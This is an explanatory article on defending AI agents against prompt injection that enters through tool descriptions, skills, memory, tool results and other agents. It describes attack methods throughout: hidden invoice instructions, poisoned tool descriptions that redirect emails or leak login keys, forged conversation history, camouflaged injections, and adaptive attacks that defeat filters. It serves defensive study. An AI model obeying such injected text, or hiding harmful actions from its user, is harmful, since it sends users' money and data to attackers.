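# Defending AI agents against attacks that enter through trusted context instead of user messages

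## What an agent reads, and which parts it treats as trusted

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads input, decides on an action, calls a software tool and reads the result. People use agents to answer email, write code, book travel and pay bills. Much of what an agent reads comes from sources other than its user. Tool makers write the tool descriptions, strangers write the emails and web pages that the agent opens, and its memory holds notes from earlier sessions. Anyone who can write to one of these sources may be able to steer the agent. Many systems run a separate safety filter that blocks or flags content before the agent uses it, but a filter that inspects only the user's message misses attacks that arrive by other routes.

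The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. The *context* is all the text and images that the model receives at one step. A *channel* is a route by which content enters the context.

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's account of the harness behind its coding agent, describes the context as a list of items. Most items have a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give the content. The roles, from highest priority to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. At the start of a session, the list opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a block of general instructions. The harness then adds a developer message about file and network permissions, any developer instructions from the user's settings, standing instructions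 that Codex gathers from several sources, and a note on the working directory. The user's typed message comes after these items, of which there can be as many as seven.

The model answers with either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list back. Each new list begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a sentence added at the second step is still there at the fiftieth. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far.

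Some agents also load skills, which are installable packages of instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts and files. According to *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, a guide on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, the model itself decides when a skill is relevant enough to load. Many agents also keep a memory across sessions and exchange messages with other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists both features among the differences between an agent and a plain language model. The full list of channels is the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills, standing instruction files, memory, messages from other agents, the user's message, and tool results.

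Everything an agent reads reaches the model as one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares language models with databases. Attackers once typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command whatever it contains. A language model has no such mechanism. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before, including the role labels. Training can make a model more likely to respect those labels, but nothing outside the model enforces them. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with real powers that someone with fewer powers can trick into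 using them, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

### How a channel comes to be trusted

A trusted channel is one whose content the harness or the model acts on without checking who wrote it. The harness makes some channels trusted. For example, Codex puts tool definitions from OpenAI in the same field near the top of the context as definitions from outside servers, which the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The standing instructions carry the user's role, the same rank as the words the user typed, even if a colleague or a stranger wrote the file they came from, because a role only records where the harness put the text.

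Other channels have no rank, but the model acts on them anyway. A tool result is supposed to be information, yet a model that finds instructions in an email may follow them as though its user had asked. Skills are an awkward case because they are instructions by design. *ClawGuard* (2026), a defence that checks tool calls before they run, points out that a hostile addition to a skill file reads just like legitimate guidance unless someone compares it with the user's goal.

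### Direct and indirect injection

Attacks that exploit this missing boundary are called *prompt injection*. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was normally the user. In *direct* prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in the user's message. In *indirect* prompt injection, they are in other content the agent reads.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, a stranger plants text where a model is likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page or in an email, and so remotely affects other people's systems. Earlier work had assumed that users attacked their own chatbot. The team demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

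*AgentVisor* (2026) gives the distinction a compact form. The tool call that an agent makes at step t is a function of four inputs:

Tₜ = A(S, U, Hₜ₋₁, Cₜ)

Here S is the system prompt, U the user's request, Hₜ₋₁ the history so far and Cₜ the content retrieved from outside. A direct attack adds text to U, while an indirect attack adds text to Cₜ and leaves U unaltered. The formula has no separate term for skills or long-term memory, but *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats attacks through each of these as a threat model separate from direct and indirect attacks.

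The channel an attack uses does not show whose purpose it serves. In most published work, a third party turns an honest user's agent against that user. But a user who wants something the developer has forbidden may also avoid the filter on user messages by putting the request in a file or another unfiltered channel. Greshake's team also describes honest users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into the chat, which puts the attacker's instructions in the user's message.

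The standard a defence can use depends on whether the user is honest. If so, it can judge the agent's actions against the user's request. *ClawGuard*, for example, checks each proposed tool call against a policy the user has confirmed. That confirmation is worthless when the user is malicious and wants the forbidden action, so only the developer's or operator's rules can serve as the standard. *ClawGuard* excludes direct prompt injection from its scope. Good results against third-party attacks are weak evidence of how well a system handles attacks by its own users.

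### Who can write what, and when

| Attacker | What they can write | When it reaches the agent | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | An email, web page, file, review or payment description | During the task, when a tool returns it | Usually only the agent's final reply |
| Publisher of a tool or skill | The tool's description, or the skill's instructions and scripts | Descriptions before any call; skills when the model loads them | A tool or skill that seems to work as advertised |
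| Someone able to write to memory | A false fact, a rule or a forged permission | In an earlier session, possibly weeks before | An ordinary task with nothing new in it |
| Compromised fellow agent | Messages and results that it passes to other agents | At any hand-over between agents | Usually only the combined answer |
| Malicious user | Their own message, and any file or note they supply | Whenever they choose | Everything shown to users; the operator is the one in the dark |

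An attacker needs very little access for the first row. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They found that anyone who could send a customer money could also write into the assistant's context, because the sender fills in each transfer's description. Their test transfer was for €0.02, and the customer only had to ask about recent transactions for the assistant to read the description.

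A tool's publisher can attack an agent without writing malicious code. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls only the tool's description, while the program behind it stays harmless, so a scan of the code would find nothing wrong. Checking a tool once at installation is not enough either, because MCP servers can change the list of tools they offer during a session, as Bolin notes.

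An attack through an agent's memory can take effect long after it enters. Chu describes a scenario in which a document from a routine web search alters an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu also describes a single compromised sub-agent that spreads an attacker's aims through a company's whole network of agents, because the agents trust messages from their peers.

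Honest users would have trouble noticing these attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required entrants to make an agent take a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply. Entrants did this thousands of times. Most agent products keep a log of tool calls, but the logs are too long and complicated for most people to check.

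### How researchers measure a defence

The usual figure is the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim, or the share of scenarios in which they achieve it within k attempts. Many such figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has a set of honest user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases: 40 × 6 pairs for the office, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank. Later versions have more than 900 security cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

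The attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the money was transferred or the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
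- *utility under attack*, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- *targeted attack success rate*, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent's security score only makes sense alongside its score on ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure. An incompetent agent can score nearly as well. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. Those models are now outdated, but security scores can still mislead in the same way.

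Repetition matters because models do not respond identically each time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5%, that chance reaches 50% after about 139 attempts. A success rate of 0.5% was the lowest in a competition run by Dziemian's team, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. The highest rate was 8.5%, and every model failed at least once. Successes rose in step with attempts throughout, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. However, entrants had the advantage of reading the conversation before writing their attack and knowing the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world success rates.

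Real attempts are not fully independent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five attacker goals in AgentDojo against an agent running on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every goal had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The shortfall means that some goals stayed hard no matter how often the testers tried them, which the average doesn't show.

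The choice of attacks is a larger source of distortion. A fixed list tests a defence only against past attacks, whereas an *adaptive* attack is tailored to the defence it faces. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on the rest. The success rate rose from 11%, for the strongest attack already in the benchmark, to 81% with the new attacks, which also worked in the other three workplaces. A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high rate still shows that a defence is vulnerable.

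An agent's vulnerability also depends on which channel carries the attack. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models and put the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order when the channel changed, so a buyer who picked the safer of two models by testing one channel would often have picked the wrong one for the other. For most models, testing only outputs came close to finding the worse of the two rates. It understated that rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points, though a few models pulled the mean up to 9.1.

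### An invoice to pay

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice that came by email, but the bank account on the invoice isn't the supplier's. The agent reads the amount and bank details from the email and calls the payment tool.

AgentDojo's bank includes a similar task, paying the bill in a named file, and pairs it with attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, uses almost the same story in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* to ask who should bear the loss. Criminals have already tried something similar. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, carried false invoices for around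 $88,000, with a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for any agent that processed the mail.

The case is hard because only the recipient is wrong. The owner asked for the payment, the agent uses the proper tool, and the amount may match a real debt. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay known suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who gets paid, and the owner's one-line request does not specify which the agent has.

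The false account number can also reach the payment tool in two ways. The email may contain a concealed instruction to use new bank details, which is indirect prompt injection, or the invoice may print the wrong number with no instruction anywhere. In the second case, a search for hostile instructions would find nothing, and a model that ignored every command in its incoming mail would still pay the thief. Catching the false number requires comparing it with a record that the email's sender could not have written.

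## Safety filters: what they inspect and what they miss

The simplest safety filters use lists of rules to search text for known attack phrases or invisible characters and flag any match. Rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only what someone has thought to list. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each new text and flags those that reach a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

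Developers can also use a full language model as a judge. The judge can compare the text with the user's request and may spot an attack in unfamiliar wording. But each check requires another model call, and the judge is itself vulnerable to injection.

After an alarm, the harness can stop the task, delete the suspicious passage, ask the user what to do, or pass the request to a different model. This choice determines how much damage a false alarm does. Stopping the task always does some damage, while deleting one harmless sentence from an email may not do any.

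### The coverage gap

Adding a term for tool and skill descriptions to *AgentVisor*'s formula for the agent's next action gives

a = A(s, u, h, d, o)

Here s is the system text, u the user's message, h the history and memory, d the descriptions, and o the observations, such as web pages and tool results. A filter on user messages computes F(u), which is either "pass" or "block".

A filter that reads only the user's message gives the same result whether or not an attacker has altered the trusted context, even though the agent may act differently. It therefore blocks these attacks at the same rate as it blocks the same requests when there is no attack. If it wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, it will also block 1% of the attacks. A better classifier or judge would not raise that rate, because the user's message contains no evidence of the attack.

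The same reasoning applies to changes in s, h or d, as long as the attacker doesn't change the user's message, u. If the attack also requires changing u, the filter has a chance to catch it.

This argument shows what a filter on u cannot detect. The amount of harm depends on how readily agents obey instructions from the other channels, which has to be measured by experiment.

### What CIBER measured

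*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) compared four kinds of attack on two agents that write and run code. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the model's code for forbidden commands, then runs it in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer. The study tested three small open models on OpenCodeInterpreter, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on OpenInterpreter. It also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter so that one model appeared in both agents.

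The 25 risk scenarios, such as reading sensitive files, came from RedCode, an earlier benchmark. The team ran each scenario 30 times, for a total of 750 tests per combination of agent, model and attack. An attack counted as a success only if a check of the sandbox confirmed the harmful effect, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply. The table gives average success rates for attacks in ordinary language.

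| Attack | What the attacker changes | OpenCodeInterpreter | OpenInterpreter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated history | The conversation record and the user's message | 70.9% | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| Altered tool output | The code about to run, or the result of running it | 76.5% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Direct injection | The user's message | 55.5% | 64.7% | 59.4% |
| System-prompt trigger | The system prompt, plus a trigger in the user's message | 10.2% | 33.9% | 20.3% |

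Ba and colleagues conclude that current defences filter the user's input and neglect tool output and history. That may well be true of many products, but the experiment did not test it, because it never switched a user-message filter on or off. OpenInterpreter has no safety filter between the model and the terminal, and OpenCodeInterpreter checks the code about to run, regardless of which channel prompted it. The experiment therefore measured how two agents responded to four attacks, and none of the differences in the results came from a filter that caught one attack and missed another. A direct test would run every attack with and without a user-message filter. If the paper's conclusion is right, the filter would reduce the success rate of direct injection but barely change that of altered tool output.

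Altered tool output scored 21 points higher than direct injection on OpenCodeInterpreter but only 0.8 points higher on OpenInterpreter, where GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable to the direct attack. The two agents faced different attacks under the same name. On OpenInterpreter, the attacker tampered with results that the model then read, so the model could still refuse. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the attacker replaced the model's own code with hostile code just before it ran, which gave the model no chance to refuse. Anyone who can do that already controls part of the harness. The 76.5% score therefore mostly measures how well the sandbox and the code check contain hostile code, rather than whether models trust what their tools return.

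A user-message filter can inspect the harmful request in the history attack, because the request sits in the user's message, as it does in direct injection. The attack also adds a forged record in which the agent complied with such a request and was praised for it. A filter would have about the same chance of catching the request in both cases, but comparing them shows roughly how much the forged record adds. The average success rate rises from 59.4% with direct injection to 73.3% with the history attack, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenInterpreter it rises from 67.5% to 87.1%. The forged record evidently made the models themselves less likely to refuse. However, an attacker needs far more access to forge the conversation record than to send someone an email.

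Attacks through the system prompt succeeded least often, even though it has the highest rank of any channel. This counts against a simple rule that more trusted channels are more dangerous. The attacks failed partly because the weaker models weren't capable enough to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker planted a conditional rule in the system prompt, and the three small models responded to its trigger in at most 7.6% of tests. GPT-4o responded in 86.3% of tests and carried out the harmful action in 59.3%. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the six models, responded in 45.1% but carried out the harmful action in only 13.7%.

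All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Sakib's team found that the more vulnerable channel varies by model. CIBER is therefore weak evidence about which channel is worst in a current agent, though it is good evidence that those six models would often run harmful code whichever channel the request came through.

### Screening every channel

The obvious fix is to filter everything that enters the context. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFEHARNESS* by building the filter into the harness. They argue that a guardrail at the conversational interface has too little information. If a poisoned tool result leads to a harmful tool call, a check outside the harness can inspect the call but has no record of the text that caused it.

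SafeHarness's input layer reads the user's message and the history before the first model call, and each tool result before the model receives it. It works in stages:

1. The harness strips hidden characters and comments, and converts look-alike characters to a standard form.
2. It searches the text for known attack patterns.
3. If a pattern matches, a separate judge model extracts the factual content and drops any commands that try to override the system's behaviour.

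This order saves money because most text never needs the judge, but hostile text that matches no listed pattern skips the most capable check. An optional setting sends everything to the judge, which adds a model call for each piece of text. The filter also labels each piece with its source. When it flags something, the harness examines the agent's next action more strictly. For tool descriptions, SafeHarness instead signs each one at registration and blocks the tool if the text later changes.

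Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, using DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes and three kinds of harness. The five attack conditions targeted the task description, tool results, tool descriptions, conversation history, and all four together. One of the rival defences was an external filter on the agent's input and output, so of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to the on-off test missing from CIBER. Adding the filter lowered the attack success rate by 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the harness and mode. A safety policy in the system prompt, with no filter, lowered it by 7.9 to 13.6 points, and the full SafeHarness system lowered it by 16.5 to 24.7 points.

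In the simplest harness, with DeepSeek's non-thinking mode, these reductions took the rate from 49.2% to 45.0% with the external filter, 38.7% with the system-prompt policy and 26.4% with SafeHarness. More than a quarter of attacks still worked under the best set-up. SafeHarness also combines its input filter with three other layers, which check tool calls, restrict the agent's powers and undo damage, so its totals don't show how much of the gain came from reading more channels. The averages also mix attacks in the task description, which an external filter can see, with attacks elsewhere. The results are therefore consistent with the coverage argument, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage.

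In two of the three harnesses, security came with little loss of ordinary performance. In the third, where a second agent reviewed every action, the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9% in the non-thinking mode. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to blocked unsafe completions, since the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 48.1% to 59.4%.

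Other filters remove instructions from tool results so that the agent can carry on with the rest. PromptArmor (Shi et al., 2025) asks an ordinary language model to find injected instructions and delete them before the agent reads the text. The paper reports that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, with miss and false alarm rates also below 1%. DataFilter (Wang et al., 2025) uses a model trained for the task, which reads the user's request along with the incoming text to help it decide what to remove. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on several benchmarks.

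Removing instructions works best on channels that should contain only information. A bank's list of recent transactions shouldn't contain instructions, so a filter can safely delete any it finds there. But a skill consists of instructions, so removing them all would leave it empty. Some tool results also legitimately contain many instructions. If a user asks an agent to set up a program by following its documentation, the agent needs the commands in that documentation. In these cases, the filter has to judge which instructions serve the user, which is much harder than detecting instructions.

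### The arithmetic of false alarms

Screening every channel gives a filter far more texts to judge, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose a company's agents read a million tool results, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter detects 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Hostile texts caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Total alerts: 99 + 9,999 = 10,098

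Only 99 of 10,098 alerts are real, or slightly less than 1%. In general, if π is the share of hostile texts, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate r. In this example, perfect detection would catch one more attack but leave all 9,999 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from the assumed 1% to about 0.01%.

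False alarms are more likely in long tasks. If an agent reads 50 harmless results and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the filter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A harness that stopped at every alarm would interrupt about two in five of these harmless tasks. If it asked users whether to continue instead, they would soon learn to click through the warnings.

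The calculation explains the appeal of filters that delete a passage and of systems that use an alarm only to trigger a closer check, as SafeHarness does. It also shows why a detection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a developer can push it towards 100% by lowering the threshold, which gives users more false alarms.

### Hostile text that looks like ordinary content

Many filters look for conspicuous signs of injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, but an attacker can leave these out. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, studied hostile text that matches the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document. In Pai's earlier work, standard detectors missed more than 90% of such text, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 missed all of it while catching openly worded attacks.

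The follow-up measured whether attacks succeeded, as well as whether a detector noticed them. Pai placed openly worded and camouflaged attacks in 45 synthetic tasks with financial, legal and general documents, and gave them to three smaller models. Llama Guard 4 blocked any document that it classed as unsafe. It did well against the open attacks, cutting their success rate from 38.9% to 6.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 21.1% to 8.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. It made almost no difference to the camouflaged ones:

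| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Each Llama Guard figure in this table comes from only 45 trials, so the differences from the no-defence column could easily be noise. Meta also designed Llama Guard as a general content-safety classifier, to recognise things like violent or criminal material, so these results may understate how well filters built specifically for injection would work.

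Paraphrasing did best. Before the agent saw a document, Claude Haiku rewrote it in neutral language, which tended to remove the authoritative phrasing that the attacks relied on. Paraphrasing did not depend on detecting attacks, so attackers gained less by avoiding detection. It also raised the share of completed tasks on all three models. Llama Guard lowered that share on all three, for example from 94.4% to 77.8% on Claude Haiku, because blocking a poisoned document also removes the legitimate material in it. Pai also tried marking retrieved text as untrusted, which more than halved the success rate of camouflaged attacks on Claude Haiku but had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

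Paraphrasing worked least well on financial documents, where it still let through between 3.3% and 13.3% of the camouflaged attacks, depending on the model. Financial writing is full of firm recommendations, so a planted one can survive a faithful rewrite. Across the study, 91 of the 141 successful attacks that Pai classified produced an answer with the same structure as a legitimate one, and neither the document nor the answer contained anything obviously out of place.

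CIBER reports a similar finding about rules. Ba and colleagues expressed the same harmful goals as explicit code, as ordinary requests and as step-by-step descriptions in prose. On average, attacks succeeded 48.4% of the time as code, 55.6% as ordinary requests and 62.5% as descriptions. With OpenCodeInterpreter, which checks code for forbidden syntax, the rejection rate for direct attacks fell from about 37.5% for code to about 14.6% for descriptions. These rates include refusals by the models themselves, so neither the rejections nor the drop can be attributed to the code check alone. The models also tended to refuse openly destructive acts, such as deleting files, and to accept acts that are harmful only in context, such as reading a sensitive file. Developers often have legitimate reasons to read configuration files and passwords, so a filter that sees only the text of such a request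 cannot tell whether it is harmful.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including filters and methods based on prompting and training, with adaptive attacks tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

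Filters are exposed to adaptive attacks because an attacker who can learn whether an attempt got through can keep revising it until one does, while the filter stays the same until its developer updates it. A standard benchmark is therefore not enough to support the near-zero figures for PromptArmor and DataFilter. PromptArmor's developers did try adaptive attacks and reported that it withstood them, but a defence's own developers have less reason than an outsider to keep trying after their first attacks fail.

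Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has since gone through a similar reversal. Cornelißen (2026), in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned, but that a researcher then published a targeted attack that worked in up to 80% of runs.

The product in that case was Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which software instead of the user approves most of the agent's actions.

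### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Auto mode combines two filters, which Anthropic describes in the September 2026 system card reporting safety tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1. The first is a set of *probes* that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The second is a classifier that examines the agent's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

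A check on outgoing actions can catch an attack regardless of which channel it came through. An instruction in a tool description or an old memory may never pass through a filter on tool results, but the agent still has to make a tool call before it can send an email or delete a file. The check can still miss a harmful call that looks just like a proper one.

The system card reports attack success with and without these safeguards. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through repeated trials. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table below covers models that reason at length before they answer, and its last column shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

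| Test | Model | Success per attempt without safeguards | Success per attempt with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 and 39 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
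| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 and 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use rows are the probes alone. In the browser row they are the whole of auto mode.

The probes help in coding. Against the stronger attacker, they stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Fable 5.1. But they fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios that the attacker could break without them. They would therefore hinder an attacker with one attempt much more than an attacker with 200, who would usually get through eventually. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and real attackers risk detection with every attempt. By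 comparison, on a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks from earlier public competitions, only 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, even without probes.

None of the attacks in the browser test succeeded, but they were not tailored to auto mode. Professional testers had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, and that bound would apply only to attacks of the same kind. The test also compares no safeguards with both filters together, so it does not show how much the action classifier added to the probes. The results don't include a false-alarm rate either, so readers can't work out how many legitimate tasks the safeguards disrupted.

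Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version on November 9, so the figures above are for the previous generation. The lesson about repeated attempts is less likely to become outdated than the percentages.

### When two layers fail together

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode would have to defeat both filters independently. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

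P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% get past both. If it misses all of them, 10% get past both and the second filter adds no protection.

The coding results allow a rough check for this if we treat the model itself as one layer and the probes as the other. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, so about 20% of the attacks that would have worked still did. If the probes were equally good at stopping the attacks that work on Sonnet 5, its rate would have fallen from 19.47% to about 3.9%, but it fell only to 15.76%. The probes apparently tended to miss the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5, the most robust model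 in that test. This evidence is only suggestive, because the attacker may have sent different texts to different models, and the probes may not work equally well on every model.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier for requests related to cyberattacks, and when it flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 in that test were against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The flagged requests may have been more dangerous, so the switch to the older model may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a filter meant to stop users from misusing the model regularly sent honest users' work to a model that attackers could hijack. Anthropic says it is working on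 these interactions.

Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions are most likely to fail together when both the text and the action look ordinary. The false invoice with no hidden instruction looks like any other invoice to the probes, and the resulting payment, for the right amount, looks ordinary to the action classifier.

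## Tool and skill descriptions

A tool description explains what a tool does and how to call it. A model can't use an unfamiliar tool without one, so every agent that connects to outside tools reads text written by the tools' developers. Skills often come from outsiders too.

### How descriptions reach the model

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, describe how it delivers tool descriptions:

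1. The host, which is the application that contains the agent, connects to one or more MCP servers.
2. Each server announces its tools by sending their names and descriptions in ordinary language.
3. The host loads these into the model's context, often as part of the system prompt.

A hostile description enters at the second step, before the user makes a request. The protocol includes no check that a description is accurate or harmless.

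*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as loading in two stages. The harness first puts only the skill's name, location and short description in the system prompt, and the model opens the main instruction file later if it needs it. The description therefore reaches the model in every session, even if the skill is never used.

Models have good reason to rely on tool and skill descriptions, because they have no other source to check for details such as the required date format or which tool must run first. Honest descriptions contain many such instructions, so a hostile one doesn't stand out. Users can easily miss it because many applications show them a shortened version of the text that the model reads.

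### Influence without a call

An agent doesn't have to call a tool for its description to do harm. In the formula a = A(s, u, h, d, o), the term d stands for all the descriptions together:

d = (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

When the model decides how to call tool 1, it has also read d₂, the description of tool 2. A false statement in d₂ about tool 1 can therefore change the call.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) shows that one tool's description can change how an agent uses another tool. The company, which develops security software for agents, connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a trusted server with an email tool and a hostile server with a tool for adding numbers. The description of the adding tool contained false information about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed recipient was visible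 only in the arguments of the email call.

The adding tool needed no access to email, because the trusted tool carried out the attack. Removing the hostile tool's permissions would not have helped, and a log of tool names would have listed only the trusted one. The same kind of attack could redirect the small firm's invoice payment through a false statement in an unrelated tool's description, even if the supplier's email and the bank's payment tool are both genuine.

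### Three threat models

In the simplest case, the description already contains malicious instructions when the user installs the tool. Invariant Labs published the first warning about this in April 2025 and named the attack *tool poisoning*. In the lab's first experiment, Cursor read private files, including login keys, and passed their contents to the malicious server as an argument in an ordinary-looking tool call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full argument.

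A description can also start out harmless and change after the user has approved it. The publisher may have planned this, or someone else may have taken over the publisher's account or code repository. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* summarises an earlier case that the company calls SkillJacking. The takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use affected 134,000 agents. These figures are AIR's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection for agent add-ons. The skills' maintainers had done nothing hostile, so checking their reputation would not have helped.

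In the third case, the description stays harmless but directs the agent to fetch other content later, such as a web page with current instructions or the latest version of a helper program. Whoever controls that content can change it at any time without changing the approved description.

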